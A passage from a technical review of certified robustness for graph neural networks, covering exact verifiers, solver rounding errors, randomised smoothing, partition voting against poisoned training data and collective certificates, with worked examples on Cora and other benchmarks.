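The order of the edges makes the largest difference of any single part. Removing all the parts slows sum aggregation by a factor of more than 2,000.

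Budget-aware bounds made no measurable difference to RobLight on Cora, although they more than halved SCIP-MPNN's average time on ENZYMES. One likely reason is that RobLight already enforces the budget by counting the edits in each partial graph, so looser bounds add only a few extra splits. In a mixed-integer program, the bounds are also the constants in the constraints, so loose ones weaken every relaxed problem the solver solves. Budget-aware bounds also require sorting, which takes time in every round. Someone writing a similar search could leave them out at first.

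The search is still exponential in the number of fragile edges. Lu and colleagues measure its size with an exploration ratio $\alpha$, where a search with $m$ fragile edges takes $2^{\alpha(m+1)}$ rounds. Trying every combination of edges gives a ratio close to 1. RobLight averaged 0.29 on Cora with sum aggregation. At that ratio, a neighbourhood with 40 fragile edges would take about 3,800 rounds, and one with 80 would take about 12 million. Lu and colleagues describe the scalability of exact tools as "still extremely limited" and know of none with reported results beyond four steps and a width of 32.

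### What the exact answers show about the networks

A variant of RobLight finds the largest budget that a prediction can withstand. It starts with a large budget and lowers it whenever it finds an attack. Lu and colleagues ran this variant on the four-step networks with a limit of 600 seconds per node. For Cora with sum aggregation, a single deletion could change the predicted class of 580 nodes (21%), while 1,447 (53%) withstood every budget that the program tried. Another 664 nodes had limits between one and seven deletions, and the search ran out of time on only 17. Across all five datasets, no node with a known limit could withstand more than 11 deletions.

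These results suggest that the certified share at a budget of ten deletions adds little information to the share at a budget of five. A node that keeps its class after the first few deletions usually keeps it after all ten. One reason may be that nodes in Cora have two incoming edges on average, so many have few to lose. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on three-step networks, where most of the nodes that could be attacked changed class within three edits.

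The two teams got different results when they compared aggregation functions. Liu and colleagues report that mean aggregation was significantly less robust to deletions than sum or max on Cora, Citeseer and Amazon. Lu and colleagues certified almost the same share of Cora nodes at ten deletions with each function (54% for sum, 56% for max and 53% for mean). Each team trained one network per function and dataset, so the difference may come from training rather than from the aggregation functions.

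### Graph classification

For graph classification, Lu and colleagues allowed additions and deletions between any two nodes, with up to five edits and a time limit of 600 seconds. Across several combinations of local and global budgets, they had 1,128 cases from MUTAG and 3,600 from ENZYMES. With sum aggregation and one rival class, RobLight settled all the MUTAG cases and 3,385 of the ENZYMES cases, while SCIP-MPNN settled 478 and 672 respectively. SCIP-MPNN ran on these cases, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' statement that it does not implement additions.

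In most of the cases it settled here, RobLight found a counterexample. With all rivals included, it settled 3,556 of the ENZYMES cases, but only 160 of them were robust. At a budget of one edit, 109 of the 600 graphs were robust. At five edits with no tighter local limit, RobLight settled 587 graphs and certified one as robust.

Proofs also took much longer than counterexamples. With two edits in total and at most one per node, the 24 robust graphs took 55 seconds each on average, compared with 5 seconds across all settled graphs. The benchmark therefore shows that RobLight is good at finding attacks on these networks, but it is weaker evidence of how RobLight would perform on a network trained to be robust, where most cases would need a proof.

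GNNev's results on ENZYMES show the same effect. With deletions only, it settled all 600 graphs at a budget of one, 152 at five, 210 at ten and 544 at fifty. Only two of those 544 were robust. The problem gets easier again at large budgets because almost any search finds an attack.

### When to use GNNev instead

Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 revision of their paper that RobLight outperforms GNNev, but they point to two things it lacks.

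GNNev supports attribute changes. Lu and colleagues reply, in effect, that attribute changes on a fixed graph are much like the changes that tools for ordinary neural networks already handle, so those tools are a natural choice. This works for attributes alone, but someone who needs a guarantee against combined changes to attributes and graph structure still has a reason to use GNNev.

They also argue that mixed-integer methods can support a proof that an independent program can check, which RobLight does not provide. Such a proof would matter because a "robust" answer from any of these tools is only as reliable as the tool's arithmetic and code.

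### Numerical errors and checkable proofs

Mixed-integer solvers use rounded arithmetic and accept small violations of the constraints. A big-M constraint can magnify these violations because it multiplies a binary variable by an activation bound. If the bound is 10,000 and the solver accepts 0.000001 as zero, a deleted edge can still carry a message of 0.01. Bounds of this size do occur. Liu and colleagues measured intervals up to 14,692 wide at the second step in the Amazon network with sum aggregation.

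This kind of error may produce a false counterexample or a false certificate. Running the network on a false counterexample would expose it, but a false certificate is harder to detect.

Hojny and colleagues found a serious error while testing SCIP-MPNN with Gurobi as the solver. Gurobi reported several problems as infeasible, meaning they have no solution, although the open-source solver SCIP had found solutions to them. This answer is obviously wrong for SCIP-MPNN's program, because the unchanged graph always satisfies the constraints. But "infeasible" is the normal answer for a robust node in GNNev's program, so the same error there would look like a valid certificate.

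The fault was in Gurobi, whose developers fixed it in a later release. Hojny and colleagues had no time to repeat all their experiments, so they kept the old version and loosened one ReLU constraint by $10^{-11}$. This got rid of the false "infeasible" answers, but Gurobi then frequently returned solutions that violated other constraints by more than its tolerance of $10^{-6}$. They left out every case on which the solvers disagreed. For the smallest of their three local budgets, this removed 291 of the 1,880 MUTAG cases, or 15%.

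Lu and colleagues avoided Gurobi for this reason and ran SCIP-MPNN with SCIP. Their results still contain a contradiction, which they do not discuss. For one deletion on Cora with one rival class, RobLight decided all 2,708 nodes and found 2,514 robust. SCIP-MPNN decided 2,699 and found 2,541 robust, so the two tools gave opposite answers for at least 27 nodes. GNNev left 480 nodes undecided but found 194 non-robust nodes, the same number as RobLight. The error is therefore more likely to be in SCIP-MPNN's results, whether it comes from rounding or from a difference in how the tools set up the problem. With only one deletion allowed, running the network on every permitted graph would show which answers are correct.

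Comparing two tools in this way is a useful test for anyone who relies on their certificates. A checkable proof would be stronger, since it removes the need to trust the solver. For the five-node example, such a proof takes two lines. An attack needs $h_a + h_b \le 1$, and substituting $h_a = 2 - 2x$ and $h_b = 2 - 2y$ gives

$$4 - 2x - 2y \le 1.$$

The budget requires $2x + 2y \le 2$. Adding the two inequalities gives $4 \le 3$, which is false, so no attack exists. For a larger problem, the solver would have to record every split and such a contradiction for each group of graphs it ruled out. A short program could then check the record with exact fractions, without repeating the search.

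Liu and colleagues say that mixed-integer methods permit such proofs but do not report producing any with GNNev. RobLight could in principle keep a similar record, listing the splits so that a checker could recompute the bounds for each final group in exact arithmetic. In the five-node example, the record would contain one split and two groups. The checker would need the rules for interval propagation, making it longer than one that only adds inequalities but still much simpler than a commercial solver.

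## Certifying by majority vote without analysing the network

Every method up to this point follows values through the network's weights, so a new architecture needs new rules. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's predictions. It makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, runs the network on each one, and returns the class with the most votes. Write $f$ for the network, called the base classifier, and $\phi(G)$ for a random copy of the graph $G$. The smoothed classifier is

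$$g(G) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(\phi(G)) = c\big].$$

Changing a few edges changes the mix of random copies only slightly, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. That limit depends on how the analyst chooses to randomise the graph, not on the network. The proof therefore works for a network of any depth, whereas the exact tools have no reported results beyond four steps.

### How many added edges a vote withstands

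Suppose $\phi$ deletes each edge with probability 0.9 and adds none, and one class wins at least 80% of the votes for the target node. An attacker then adds $r$ edges. We can apply $\phi$ to both the original and attacked graphs, using the same random draws for the edges they share. With probability $0.9^r$, $\phi$ deletes all the new edges, so the two resulting graphs are identical and the network predicts the same class on both. Otherwise, the network could predict any class on either graph, so the attack can change the winning class's share of the votes by at most $1 - 0.9^r$.

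| Added edges $r$ | All of them disappear | Simple bound, $0.8 - (1 - 0.9^r)$ | Tighter bound, $0.8 \times 0.9^r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.610 | 0.648 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.529 | 0.583 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.456 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.390 | 0.472 |

A class with more than half the votes always wins, so the simple bound certifies three additions but not four. The bound is slightly too pessimistic because it counts every affected copy as a lost vote, although a fifth of those copies were not voting for the class anyway. The random draws for the new edges are independent of the other draws, so the class still wins 80% of the copies in which all the new edges disappear. Its total share of the votes is therefore at least $0.8 \times 0.9^r$, which certifies a fourth addition. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann,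 2020) derives this tighter bound as a special case of a more general method.

Knowing the runner-up's share can also help certify a prediction. If no rival has more than 5% of the votes, five added edges can raise a rival's share to at most $0.05 \times 0.59 + 0.41 = 0.44$. The winning class keeps at least 0.47, so its prediction is safe even though its guaranteed share is below one half.

The same vote withstands more deletions than additions. If the attacker deletes $r$ edges, the copies of the attacked graph look like those copies of the original in which the same $r$ edges happened to disappear, a fraction $0.9^r$ of the total. In the worst case, all the votes for other classes, 20% of the total, come from these copies. The winning class then has a share of $1 - 0.2/0.9^r$ of the vote on the attacked graph, which stays above one half for up to eight deletions. Like the 2020 certificate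 for GCNs, a guarantee against deletions suits a graph that may already contain inserted edges.

This certificate covers edges added anywhere in the graph without extra computation, whereas GNNev covers only those in small fragile sets. However, the network has to classify nodes from badly damaged graphs. The average node in Cora-ML has about six neighbours, but only about 0.6 in a random copy.

### The vote is a different classifier

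The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier $g$, not the original network $f$. In the five-node example of the first section, $f$ puts $t$ in class 1 if at least one of the two paths from $r$ and $s$ is intact. Each path has two edges, so it survives the random deletions with probability $0.1^2 = 0.01$. At least one path survives in about 2% of the copies, and $f$ puts $t$ in class 2 in the other 98%. The smoothed classifier therefore predicts class 2, and the tighter bound certifies this prediction against six added edges. On the original graph, $f$ predicts class 1, which the certificate does not cover.

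Anyone who wants the guarantee must therefore deploy the vote, which takes longer to run, and measure its accuracy. To keep accuracy high, Bojchevski and colleagues train the base classifier on randomly altered copies of the graph too. In their tests on Cora-ML, random changes to the word attributes sometimes improved accuracy, but heavier changes to the edges lowered it.

### Sampling and confidence

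Computing the exact vote shares would mean running the network on every possible copy, so in practice a program samples copies and calculates a lower confidence limit on the winning class's share. If the class wins 820 of 1,000 sampled votes, the lower limit at 99% confidence is about 79%, short of the 80% in the worked case. With 8,200 of 10,000 votes, the limit rises to about 81%. Even if the class wins all 1,000 votes, the limit is only about 99.5%.

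Bojchevski and colleagues use 1,000 copies to pick the winning class and a million new ones to estimate its share of the vote. They set the error probability $\alpha$ to 0.01, so each certificate has at most a 1% chance of resting on a misleading sample. If a certificate also requires upper limits on the other classes' shares, they divide $\alpha$ by the number of classes so that all the limits hold at once.

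A 1% error rate per node permits up to 28 misleading samples on average over the 2,810 nodes of Cora-ML, although most would not produce a false certificate because the node's vote margin would be larger than the certificate needs. Someone who needs 99% confidence that all the certificates are correct has to use a much smaller $\alpha$ for each node, which requires more samples or lowers the certified budgets.

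### Separate rates for adding and deleting

The simplest kind of noise flips every pair of nodes with the same probability, deleting the edge if there is one and adding one if there is not. In a sparse graph this adds far more edges than it deletes. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that at a flip probability of 1%, each node in Cora-ML gains around 28 random edges on average, several times as many as it originally had.

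A rate of 1% is also too low to prove much. If the attacker adds one edge, that edge is present in 99% of the attacked copies but only 1% of the original ones. In the worst case, a class that wins 98% of the votes on the original copies could get only 1% on the attacked ones. Higher rates would give stronger proofs but leave even less of the real graph intact.

Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use two rates, $p_-$ for deleting an existing edge or attribute and $p_+$ for adding a missing one. A low $p_+$ limits the number of random edges and attributes added, even when $p_-$ is high. The table gives the average number of attribute changes they could certify per node for a GCN, with additions and deletions certified separately.

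| Random changes to the attributes | Certified deletions | Certified additions |
|---|---|---|
| One rate, 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| $p_- = 0.6$, $p_+ = 0.01$ | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| $p_- = 0.8$, $p_+ = 0.01$ | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| $p_- = 0.8$, $p_+ = 0$ | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Switching on a few random attributes more than doubles the certified additions, from 2.14 to 4.94, but reduces the certified deletions. The choice of rates should therefore depend on the type of attack. Changes to edges were harder to certify than changes to attributes, and edge additions were the hardest. Bojchevski and colleagues suggest that when most nodes have few neighbours, adding a few edges to nodes of another class can easily mislead the network.

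### Likelihood regions

When $\phi$ both adds and deletes, the original and attacked graphs can produce the same copies, but with different probabilities. To get a tight bound, the verifier groups the copies into regions by the ratio of these two probabilities.

Suppose the attacker switches on one word attribute, with $p_- = 0.8$ and $p_+ = 0.01$.

| Copies | Probability from the original | Probability from the attacked graph | Ratio |
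|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.24 |
| With the word | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The verifier uses only the fact that the class wins 80% of the original votes, so it assumes the base classifier that the attack damages most. For that classifier, all the votes for the class come from the region with the highest ratio, because those copies become rarer after the attack. The class's share then falls to $0.8 \times 0.80/0.99 = 0.65$, which is still a majority.

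More changes create more regions, but not many. Let the attacker add $r_a$ entries and delete $r_d$. All that matters about a copy is the number $q$ of these changed entries in which it differs from the original. The ratio is

$$R(q) = \left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_a}\left(\frac{1-p_-}{p_+}\right)^{r_d}\left(\frac{p_+\,p_-}{(1-p_+)(1-p_-)}\right)^{q}.$$

The first two factors give the ratio for a copy that matches the original in every changed entry, and each entry that differs multiplies the ratio by the last fraction. There are $r_a + r_d + 1$ possible values of $q$, each with its own region, so 15 changes give 16 regions whatever the size of the graph. The verifier fills the regions in order of their ratio until it has used up the class's original share, then adds up the probabilities of the filled regions under the attacked graph.

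In *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021) use the same approach with a single flip rate. They justify the ordering with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics about the best way to tell two distributions apart. They also prove that the certified budget is tight, meaning that for any larger attack, there is a base classifier with the same vote limits for which the predicted class would lose the vote or tie. Improving the bound therefore requires information about the network or the graph.

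On Cora, Wang and colleagues' smoothed GCN had a certified accuracy of 55% for five changed edges and 49% for fifteen. Certified accuracy is the share of nodes whose prediction is both correct and certified.

Bojchevski and colleagues also compared smoothing with two certificates that analyse the network. For attribute changes, smoothing did slightly better than the 2019 linear-program method on deletions and worse on additions. For edge deletions, it certified many more nodes than the PageRank certificate with a global budget. The older certificates apply to the original networks rather than the smoothed classifiers, so these comparisons do not show that smoothing gives a tighter bound for any one classifier. They are still useful to someone choosing which classifier to deploy. Certifying all the Cora-ML test nodes with smoothing took under 25 minutes, most of it spent on sampling.

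### Using distance from the target

Ordinary smoothing treats a change next to the target node the same as a distant one, even though a message-passing network with $K$ steps uses only information from within $K$ hops of the target. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to certify against an attacker who controls several nodes and can rewrite all their attributes. An ordinary certificate would have to cover up to 2,879 attribute flips for each such node in Cora-ML.

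Their random copies delete each edge with probability $p_d$ and mask all the attributes of each node with probability $p_a$. If no message from a controlled node reaches the target, the attack cannot affect that copy's vote. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that at least one message gets through. The attack can lower the winning class's share by at most $\Delta$ and raise a rival's by at most $\Delta$, so the prediction is safe if

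$$p_{\text{top}} - \Delta > p_{\text{second}} + \Delta.$$

For a single controlled node $w$ other than the target, the message gets through only if $w$ is unmasked and at least one path to the target is intact. Scholten and colleagues bound this probability by

$$\Delta_w \le (1-p_a)\Big[1 - \prod_{\text{paths}} \big(1 - (1-p_d)^{\ell}\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the number of edges on a path and the product covers all paths of at most $K$ edges that visit no node twice. For several controlled nodes, they use $\Delta \le 1 - \prod_w (1 - \Delta_w)$ and assume that the attacker picks the nodes with the largest $\Delta_w$.

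The next table applies these formulas with $p_d = 0.31$ and $p_a = 0.794$, rates they used on Cora-ML. The last column gives the largest number of such nodes that the attacker could control while $\Delta$ stays below one half, the condition for a unanimous vote to be safe.

| Controlled node | Chance that its message gets through | Most nodes certified |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, one path | 0.142 | 4 |
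| Two hops away, one path | 0.098 | 6 |
| Two hops away, two paths | 0.149 | 4 |

If the copies only masked nodes and never deleted edges, $\Delta$ would be $1 - p_a^\rho$ for $\rho$ controlled nodes anywhere in the neighbourhood, and the limit would be three. The certificate is stronger when the controlled nodes are farther from the target, but a second path can cancel this advantage, so removing unimportant edges before classification strengthens the certificate. On Cora-ML, Scholten and colleagues cut the number of edges from 15,962 to 14,606 and obtained significantly better certificates, with accuracy unchanged at 80%. This assumes that the attacker acts after the edges have been removed and cannot influence which edges are removed.

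The method also needs fewer samples. On Cora-ML, its results stopped improving after 2,000 copies, which took 17 seconds. One reason may be that $\Delta$ caps the certified budget, so measuring a near-unanimous vote more precisely does little to raise it.

But the method needs the graph's edges as input, and its formula counts only the paths that already exist. An attacker who can add edges could create any number of new paths. In a payment network, the certificate would cover accounts that falsify their profiles but not accounts that also make new payments.

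### Fixed parts instead of random copies

Voting can also give a guarantee with no sampling error. *GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does this for graph classification. It assigns each edge to one of $T$ parts by applying a hash function, a fixed rule that turns its input into a seemingly arbitrary number, to the edge's two node numbers. The base classifier votes once on each part. Adding or deleting an edge changes only the part to which that edge is assigned, so each edit can change at most one vote.

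Suppose there are 60 parts and the top two classes have 40 and 15 votes. Each edit can move one vote from the first class to the second, which reduces the gap of 25 by two. After 12 edits the first class still leads by 28 to 27, so the certificate for 12 edits holds with certainty.

To cover attributes as well, GNNCert divides the nodes into groups and shows the classifier the attributes of one group at a time. With 30 edge parts and 20 attribute groups, there are 600 combinations, and the classifier votes once on each. Each edge appears in 20 combinations and each node's attributes in 30. If the winning class stays ahead after any 120 votes change, the certificate covers changes to six edges or to the attributes of four nodes.

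*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) extends the idea to node classification and to attackers who add nodes. An added node can have many edges, and if the hash spreads them over many parts, one node can change many votes. Li and Wang therefore replace each undirected edge with two directed ones and put all the edges that leave a node in the same part. An added node can then send messages in only one part, so it changes at most one vote on any other node, even if it connects to every other node. This argument does not cover changes to the target's own attributes, which the classifier uses in every part.

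The division also removes most of the longer paths. A message from $w$ through $u$ reaches the target only if $w$ and $u$ belong to the same part. With 60 parts, this holds for about one in 60 such paths, so most votes depend on little beyond the target's immediate neighbours.

Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% for node classification with 200 arbitrary changes. To withstand 200 changed votes, a classifier needs at least 400 parts. If the graph were Cora-ML, each part would have only about 20 of its 7,981 edges to cover 2,810 nodes, so almost every vote would depend on the target node's attributes alone.

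### Tampered training data

Partition voting can also protect against poisoning. The analyst trains a separate network on each part instead of running one trained network on every part. A poisoned label or edge then affects one network and so at most one vote. This method needs no analysis of training, but training has to be deterministic so that unaffected parts always produce the same networks.

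With $k$ parts, the certificate cannot cover more than $k/2$ changes, so large budgets need many parts. Image datasets have enough labelled examples for this. Gosch and colleagues cite a result on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, where 1,000 parts gave a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 changed labels. Graph datasets are much smaller. In Gosch and colleagues' main experiments on Cora-ML, 843 nodes have training labels, so splitting them into 80 parts leaves each part about ten labels for seven classes. This split cut the accuracy of a GCN from about 79% to near 40%, before any attack. Splitting the edges causes a similar problem, because with more than 50 parts, each network has almost no edges.

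Gosch and colleagues' remedy is to let each part generate more training data for itself. When the labels may be poisoned but the edges are trusted, every part keeps the whole graph and its own few labels. The program first spreads these labels along the edges by repeating

$$S \leftarrow \alpha \tilde A S + (1-\alpha) Y,$$

where $Y$ contains the part's labels, $S$ holds each node's score for each class, $\tilde A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, and $\alpha$ (0.9 in the experiments) controls how much a node's score depends on its neighbours. The 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class get pseudo-labels. The program then trains a network on the enlarged set, adds its most confident predictions as further pseudo-labels, and trains the network that will vote.

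When the edges may be poisoned, each part keeps all the training labels and its own few edges. A first network predicts every node's class, and pseudo-edges are added between pairs of nodes that it confidently places in the same class. A second network trains on the resulting graph, and its prediction is that part's vote.

Neither procedure weakens the guarantee, because each part uses only its own share of the suspect data. A poisoned label may produce many wrong pseudo-labels, but they all stay in one part and affect only one vote. For the same reason, the hash function must use only trusted information. Gosch and colleagues hash the node attributes, so their certificate does not cover an attacker who changes them.

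With the added data, accuracy without an attack rose to about 80% for split labels, 76% for split edges and 67% when both were split. Certified accuracy also fell more slowly as the number of poisoned items grew. But on the smaller graphs, where there is only enough data for about ten parts, the joint certificate certifies hardly any correct predictions against even one change.

On a two-class version of Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues compared their voting-based label certificate with an exact one that applies only to networks of infinite width. With 5% of the labels poisoned, certified accuracy was 66.5% for voting and 68.7% for the exact method. With 10% poisoned, it was 36.2% for voting and 32.6% for the exact method. At 5%, the voting figure had a standard deviation of 17.8 points between runs, so the two methods look comparable. Voting can also handle graphs far too large for the exact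 method.

The added data rely on neighbours usually sharing a class. In tests on synthetic graphs, the method began to help when 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class and worked well above 70%. The figure for Cora is 81%, but a payment network in which fraudsters mostly pay honest accounts could be well below the threshold. Pseudo-edges also take a lot of computation for large graphs, although the label method scales to a citation graph with 169,343 nodes.

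### A classifier that ignores edges

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is an ordinary neural network that classifies each node from its own attributes. Because it does not use edges, no edge change can affect it, during training or afterwards, and its certified accuracy against edge changes trivially equals its normal accuracy at every budget. Gosch and colleagues argue that an edge certificate with a lower certified accuracy than this has no practical value, because the MLP would be simpler and safer.

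They measured the following accuracies without an attack. APPNP is a relative of the PageRank models described earlier.

| Graph | MLP | GCN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| Citeseer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 87.5% |

For the GCN on Cora-ML, a useful certified accuracy has to fall between 74.0% and 78.8%, unless smoothing or voting improves the accuracy. On Citeseer, the MLP is already more accurate than the GCN, so even a perfect edge certificate for that GCN would be useless.

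Some published certificates fail this test. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) presents PGNNCert, a partition method that, for node classification, withstands up to 25 changes while lowering a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML only from 73% to 68%. But when Gosch and colleagues ran its code with 60 parts, its certified accuracy against edge changes was below the MLP's on every graph they tried. Their own method beat the MLP over part of the budget range. Wang and colleagues' 55% on Cora is also well below the MLP's 67.8%, though the figures come from separate experiments and are only roughly comparable.

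Smoothing can also make the vote independent of the graph's edges. If $p_+ + p_- = 1$, an edge is equally likely to appear in a copy whether or not the graph contains it. The vote then withstands any number of edge changes, but only because the copies contain no information about the graph's edges.

The comparison with the MLP also depends on the graph being certified. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) searched for edge changes that remove a smoothed classifier's certificates without changing its predictions. Changing 5% of the edges in Cora-ML lowered the classifier's certified accuracy below the MLP's. Its ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so checking its predictions against labelled nodes would not have revealed the attack.

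## Certifying many nodes against one attacker

The certified shares in the earlier sections come from checking one node at a time, assuming the attacker can use the whole budget against that node. This is the right test for someone who cares about a single account, but it is too pessimistic for someone who relies on all the predictions together, because the attacker can produce only one changed graph.

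### One hundred nodes and ten edits

Suppose 100 target nodes have K-hop neighbourhoods that do not overlap. Each prediction withstands one edit in its neighbourhood but can change after two, and the attacker can make ten edits in total. Checking each node separately certifies none of them, since the attacker could place two of the ten edits near any given node. But each changed prediction takes at least two edits, so ten edits can change at most five predictions, leaving at least 95 unchanged.

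Let $s_n(G')$ be 1 if node $n$ keeps its predicted class on the changed graph $G'$, and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\sum_n \min_{G' \in \mathcal{P}} s_n(G') \;\le\; \min_{G' \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_n s_n(G').$$

In this example, the left side, where the attacker can use a different graph against each node, is 0, and the right side, where the attacker must use one graph against all of them, is 95. A collective certificate is a lower bound on the right side. It guarantees a minimum number of surviving predictions but not which ones survive, so an analyst who needs to trust one particular prediction needs a separate certificate for it.

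### One program for all the nodes

Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, a paper first published in 2021, gave the first method for computing such a limit. It starts from an existing certificate for each node, which can come from smoothing or from an analysis of the weights. For attribute changes, the method needs two facts about each target $n$: the smallest number of edits $p_n$ that its certificate does not cover, and the set $R_n$ of nodes that can influence it. With $b_u$ edits at node $u$ and $t_n = 1$ if the attacker may have changed the prediction at $n$, the program is

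$$\max_{b,\,t} \sum_n t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{u \in R_n} b_u \ge p_n t_n \;\text{ for every } n, \qquad \sum_u b_u \le Q,$$

where every $b_u$ is a whole number and every $t_n$ is 0 or 1. Subtracting the maximum from the number of targets gives the collective certificate.

This is sound because every permitted attack satisfies the program's constraints. Edits outside $R_n$ have no effect on $n$, and if fewer than $p_n$ edits fall inside $R_n$, the node's own certificate guarantees that its prediction does not change. An attack that changes the prediction for $n$ must therefore make at least $p_n$ edits inside $R_n$, as the constraints require. The program's maximum is then at least the number of predictions that any permitted attack changes.

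For edge changes, the program has a variable for each edge and a record of which edges can influence each target. In a GCN, that record must include the edges just outside the neighbourhood that affect the degree normalisation. The program can also impose local budgets and limit how many nodes the attacker controls, even if the separate certificates ignore these constraints. If several kinds of change are possible, each node has a list of the smallest combinations that its certificate does not cover, such as three attribute deletions, or one attribute deletion and two edge deletions.

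On Cora, the time needed to solve the program with whole numbers rose from under a second to 94 hours as the budget for attribute deletions grew, and Schuchardt and colleagues could not go beyond about a dozen deletions. They therefore let $b_u$ be any non-negative number and $t_n$ any number from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. Every whole-number solution is still allowed, so the maximum can only rise and the guaranteed number of survivors can only fall. At the budgets where they could solve both versions, the relaxation lowered the certified share by at most about 4%.

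The relaxation can still do worse than separate certificates when the budget is small. Suppose ten targets all depend on the same node, each takes two edits to change, and the attacker can make only one. Separate certificates guarantee all ten, but the linear program places the edit at the shared node, sets every $t_n$ to 1/2 and guarantees only five. Fixing $t_n$ at 0 wherever $p_n$ exceeds $Q$ removes this error. The whole-number program already implies this restriction.

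### From 7 to 351 on Citeseer

Schuchardt and colleagues tested two-step networks, using 20 nodes per class for training and 20 for validation and certifying the rest. They repeated each experiment five times. For a smoothed GCN on Citeseer, the average number of certifiable deletions of word attributes rose from 7.18 to 351.73 (given as 7 and 351 in the abstract).

These are not the numbers of deletions that an average node withstands. If $\omega(r)$ is the certified share at a global budget of $r$, the paper computes

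$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_r r\,\omega(r)}{\sum_r \omega(r)},$$

which is an average of budgets weighted by the certified share at each one. In the 100-node case, separate certificates cover every node at budgets of 0 and 1 and none at 2, so $\bar r = 0.5$. The collective share falls by one percentage point for every two edits and reaches zero at 200, so $\bar r = 66.5$. No single prediction has become any harder to change. The Citeseer result likewise concerns deletions spread over a graph of 2,110 nodes, and 351 of them is about one for every six nodes.

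The certified share at a fixed budget is easier to interpret. On Cora-ML, with attribute and edge deletions allowed together, separate certificates could cover half the nodes against at most 6 attribute deletions, while the collective certificate could cover half against up to 39. The method also works with Zügner and Günnemann's linear-program certificate. For attribute additions on Citeseer, with at most 21 per node, the method raised $\bar r$ from 17.12 to 971.36.

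Once the separate certificates were available, the extra computation in the tests of attribute deletions took only 0.3 seconds for Citeseer, 2 seconds for Cora-ML and under six minutes for PubMed. For smoothed networks, Schuchardt and colleagues divided the 1% error probability by the number of nodes, so that all the certificates hold together with 99% confidence.

### Reach now limits the attacker

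A large neighbourhood makes a single target harder to check. Neighbourhood size also determines how many targets' predictions one edit can affect. In a network with few message-passing steps, an edit in one part of the graph does not affect targets in other parts.

Suppose an edit can influence at most $M$ targets and each target needs at least $p$ edits. Changing $F$ predictions requires at least $pF$ edits when we count an edit once for every changed target it influences. The attacker's $Q$ edits supply at most $QM$ in that count, so

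$$F \le \frac{QM}{p}.$$

For attribute changes, if every node has $d$ outgoing edges, $M$ is at most $1 + d + \dots + d^K$. With $Q = 10$ and $p = 2$, the limits on changed predictions are as follows.

| Outgoing edges per node | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 35 | 75 | 155 |
| 3 | 20 | 65 | 200 | 605 |
| 10 | 55 | 555 | 5,555 | 55,555 |

For a graph the size of Cora, with 2,708 nodes, the same ten edits leave almost every prediction certified in the setting at the top left of the table, but may leave none in the setting at the bottom right. Depth and density both reduce the gain, so little of it may remain on graphs like Amazon, where three steps can reach most of the nodes.

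Hubs can remove it even when the average node has few neighbours. If one hub belongs to all 100 neighbourhoods, the program lets two edits there change all 100 predictions. A local budget of at most one edit per node helps, because the attacker then needs a second edit elsewhere in each neighbourhood. On Cora-ML, limiting the attacker to one edge deletion per node more than doubled the certified share at a global budget of 1,000 deletions.

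In PageRank models, a node's prediction can depend on nodes any distance away. To certify one such model, APPNP, Schuchardt and colleagues kept only the 64 largest influences on each node, which changes the model being certified. For the PageRank certificate with local budgets only, requiring the attacker to use the same edited graph against every target may not weaken the attack at all, because the same edits are worst for all targets that share a predicted class and a rival class.

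Letting the attacker add edges between any two nodes has the same effect as unlimited reach, since the attacker can then bring any node into any neighbourhood. The 2021 experiments leave out such additions, which the paper describes as less relevant in practice. That view is hard to accept for payment networks.

### Localised smoothing

In many networks, distant nodes can influence a prediction, but only weakly. A yes-or-no record of which nodes can influence which predictions treats distant and nearby edits alike. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) replaced this record with weights.

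The method divides the graph into clusters and uses different random noise to classify each one. It adds little noise to attributes near the target, which preserves accuracy, and more to distant attributes, which makes changes there less effective. It then averages the network's score for each class over the random copies instead of counting votes. Let $\mu$ and $v$ be the mean and variance of the predicted class's score. If $\mu$ is high and $v$ is low, an attack must change the distribution of copies a lot to bring the mean down to one half.

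In the simplest case, the noise flips each binary attribute of node $u$ with probability $\theta_u$. The prediction is then safe if

$$\sum_u w_u b_u < \eta, \qquad w_u = \log\!\Big(\frac{\theta_u^2}{1-\theta_u} + \frac{(1-\theta_u)^2}{\theta_u}\Big), \qquad \eta = \log\!\Big(1 + \frac{(\mu - \tfrac12)^2}{v}\Big).$$

A flip rate of 0.2 near the target gives a weight of 1.18, and a rate of 0.4 far from it gives 0.15. If $\mu = 0.9$ and $v = 0.01$, the threshold is 2.83, so the prediction withstands two nearby changes or 18 distant ones.

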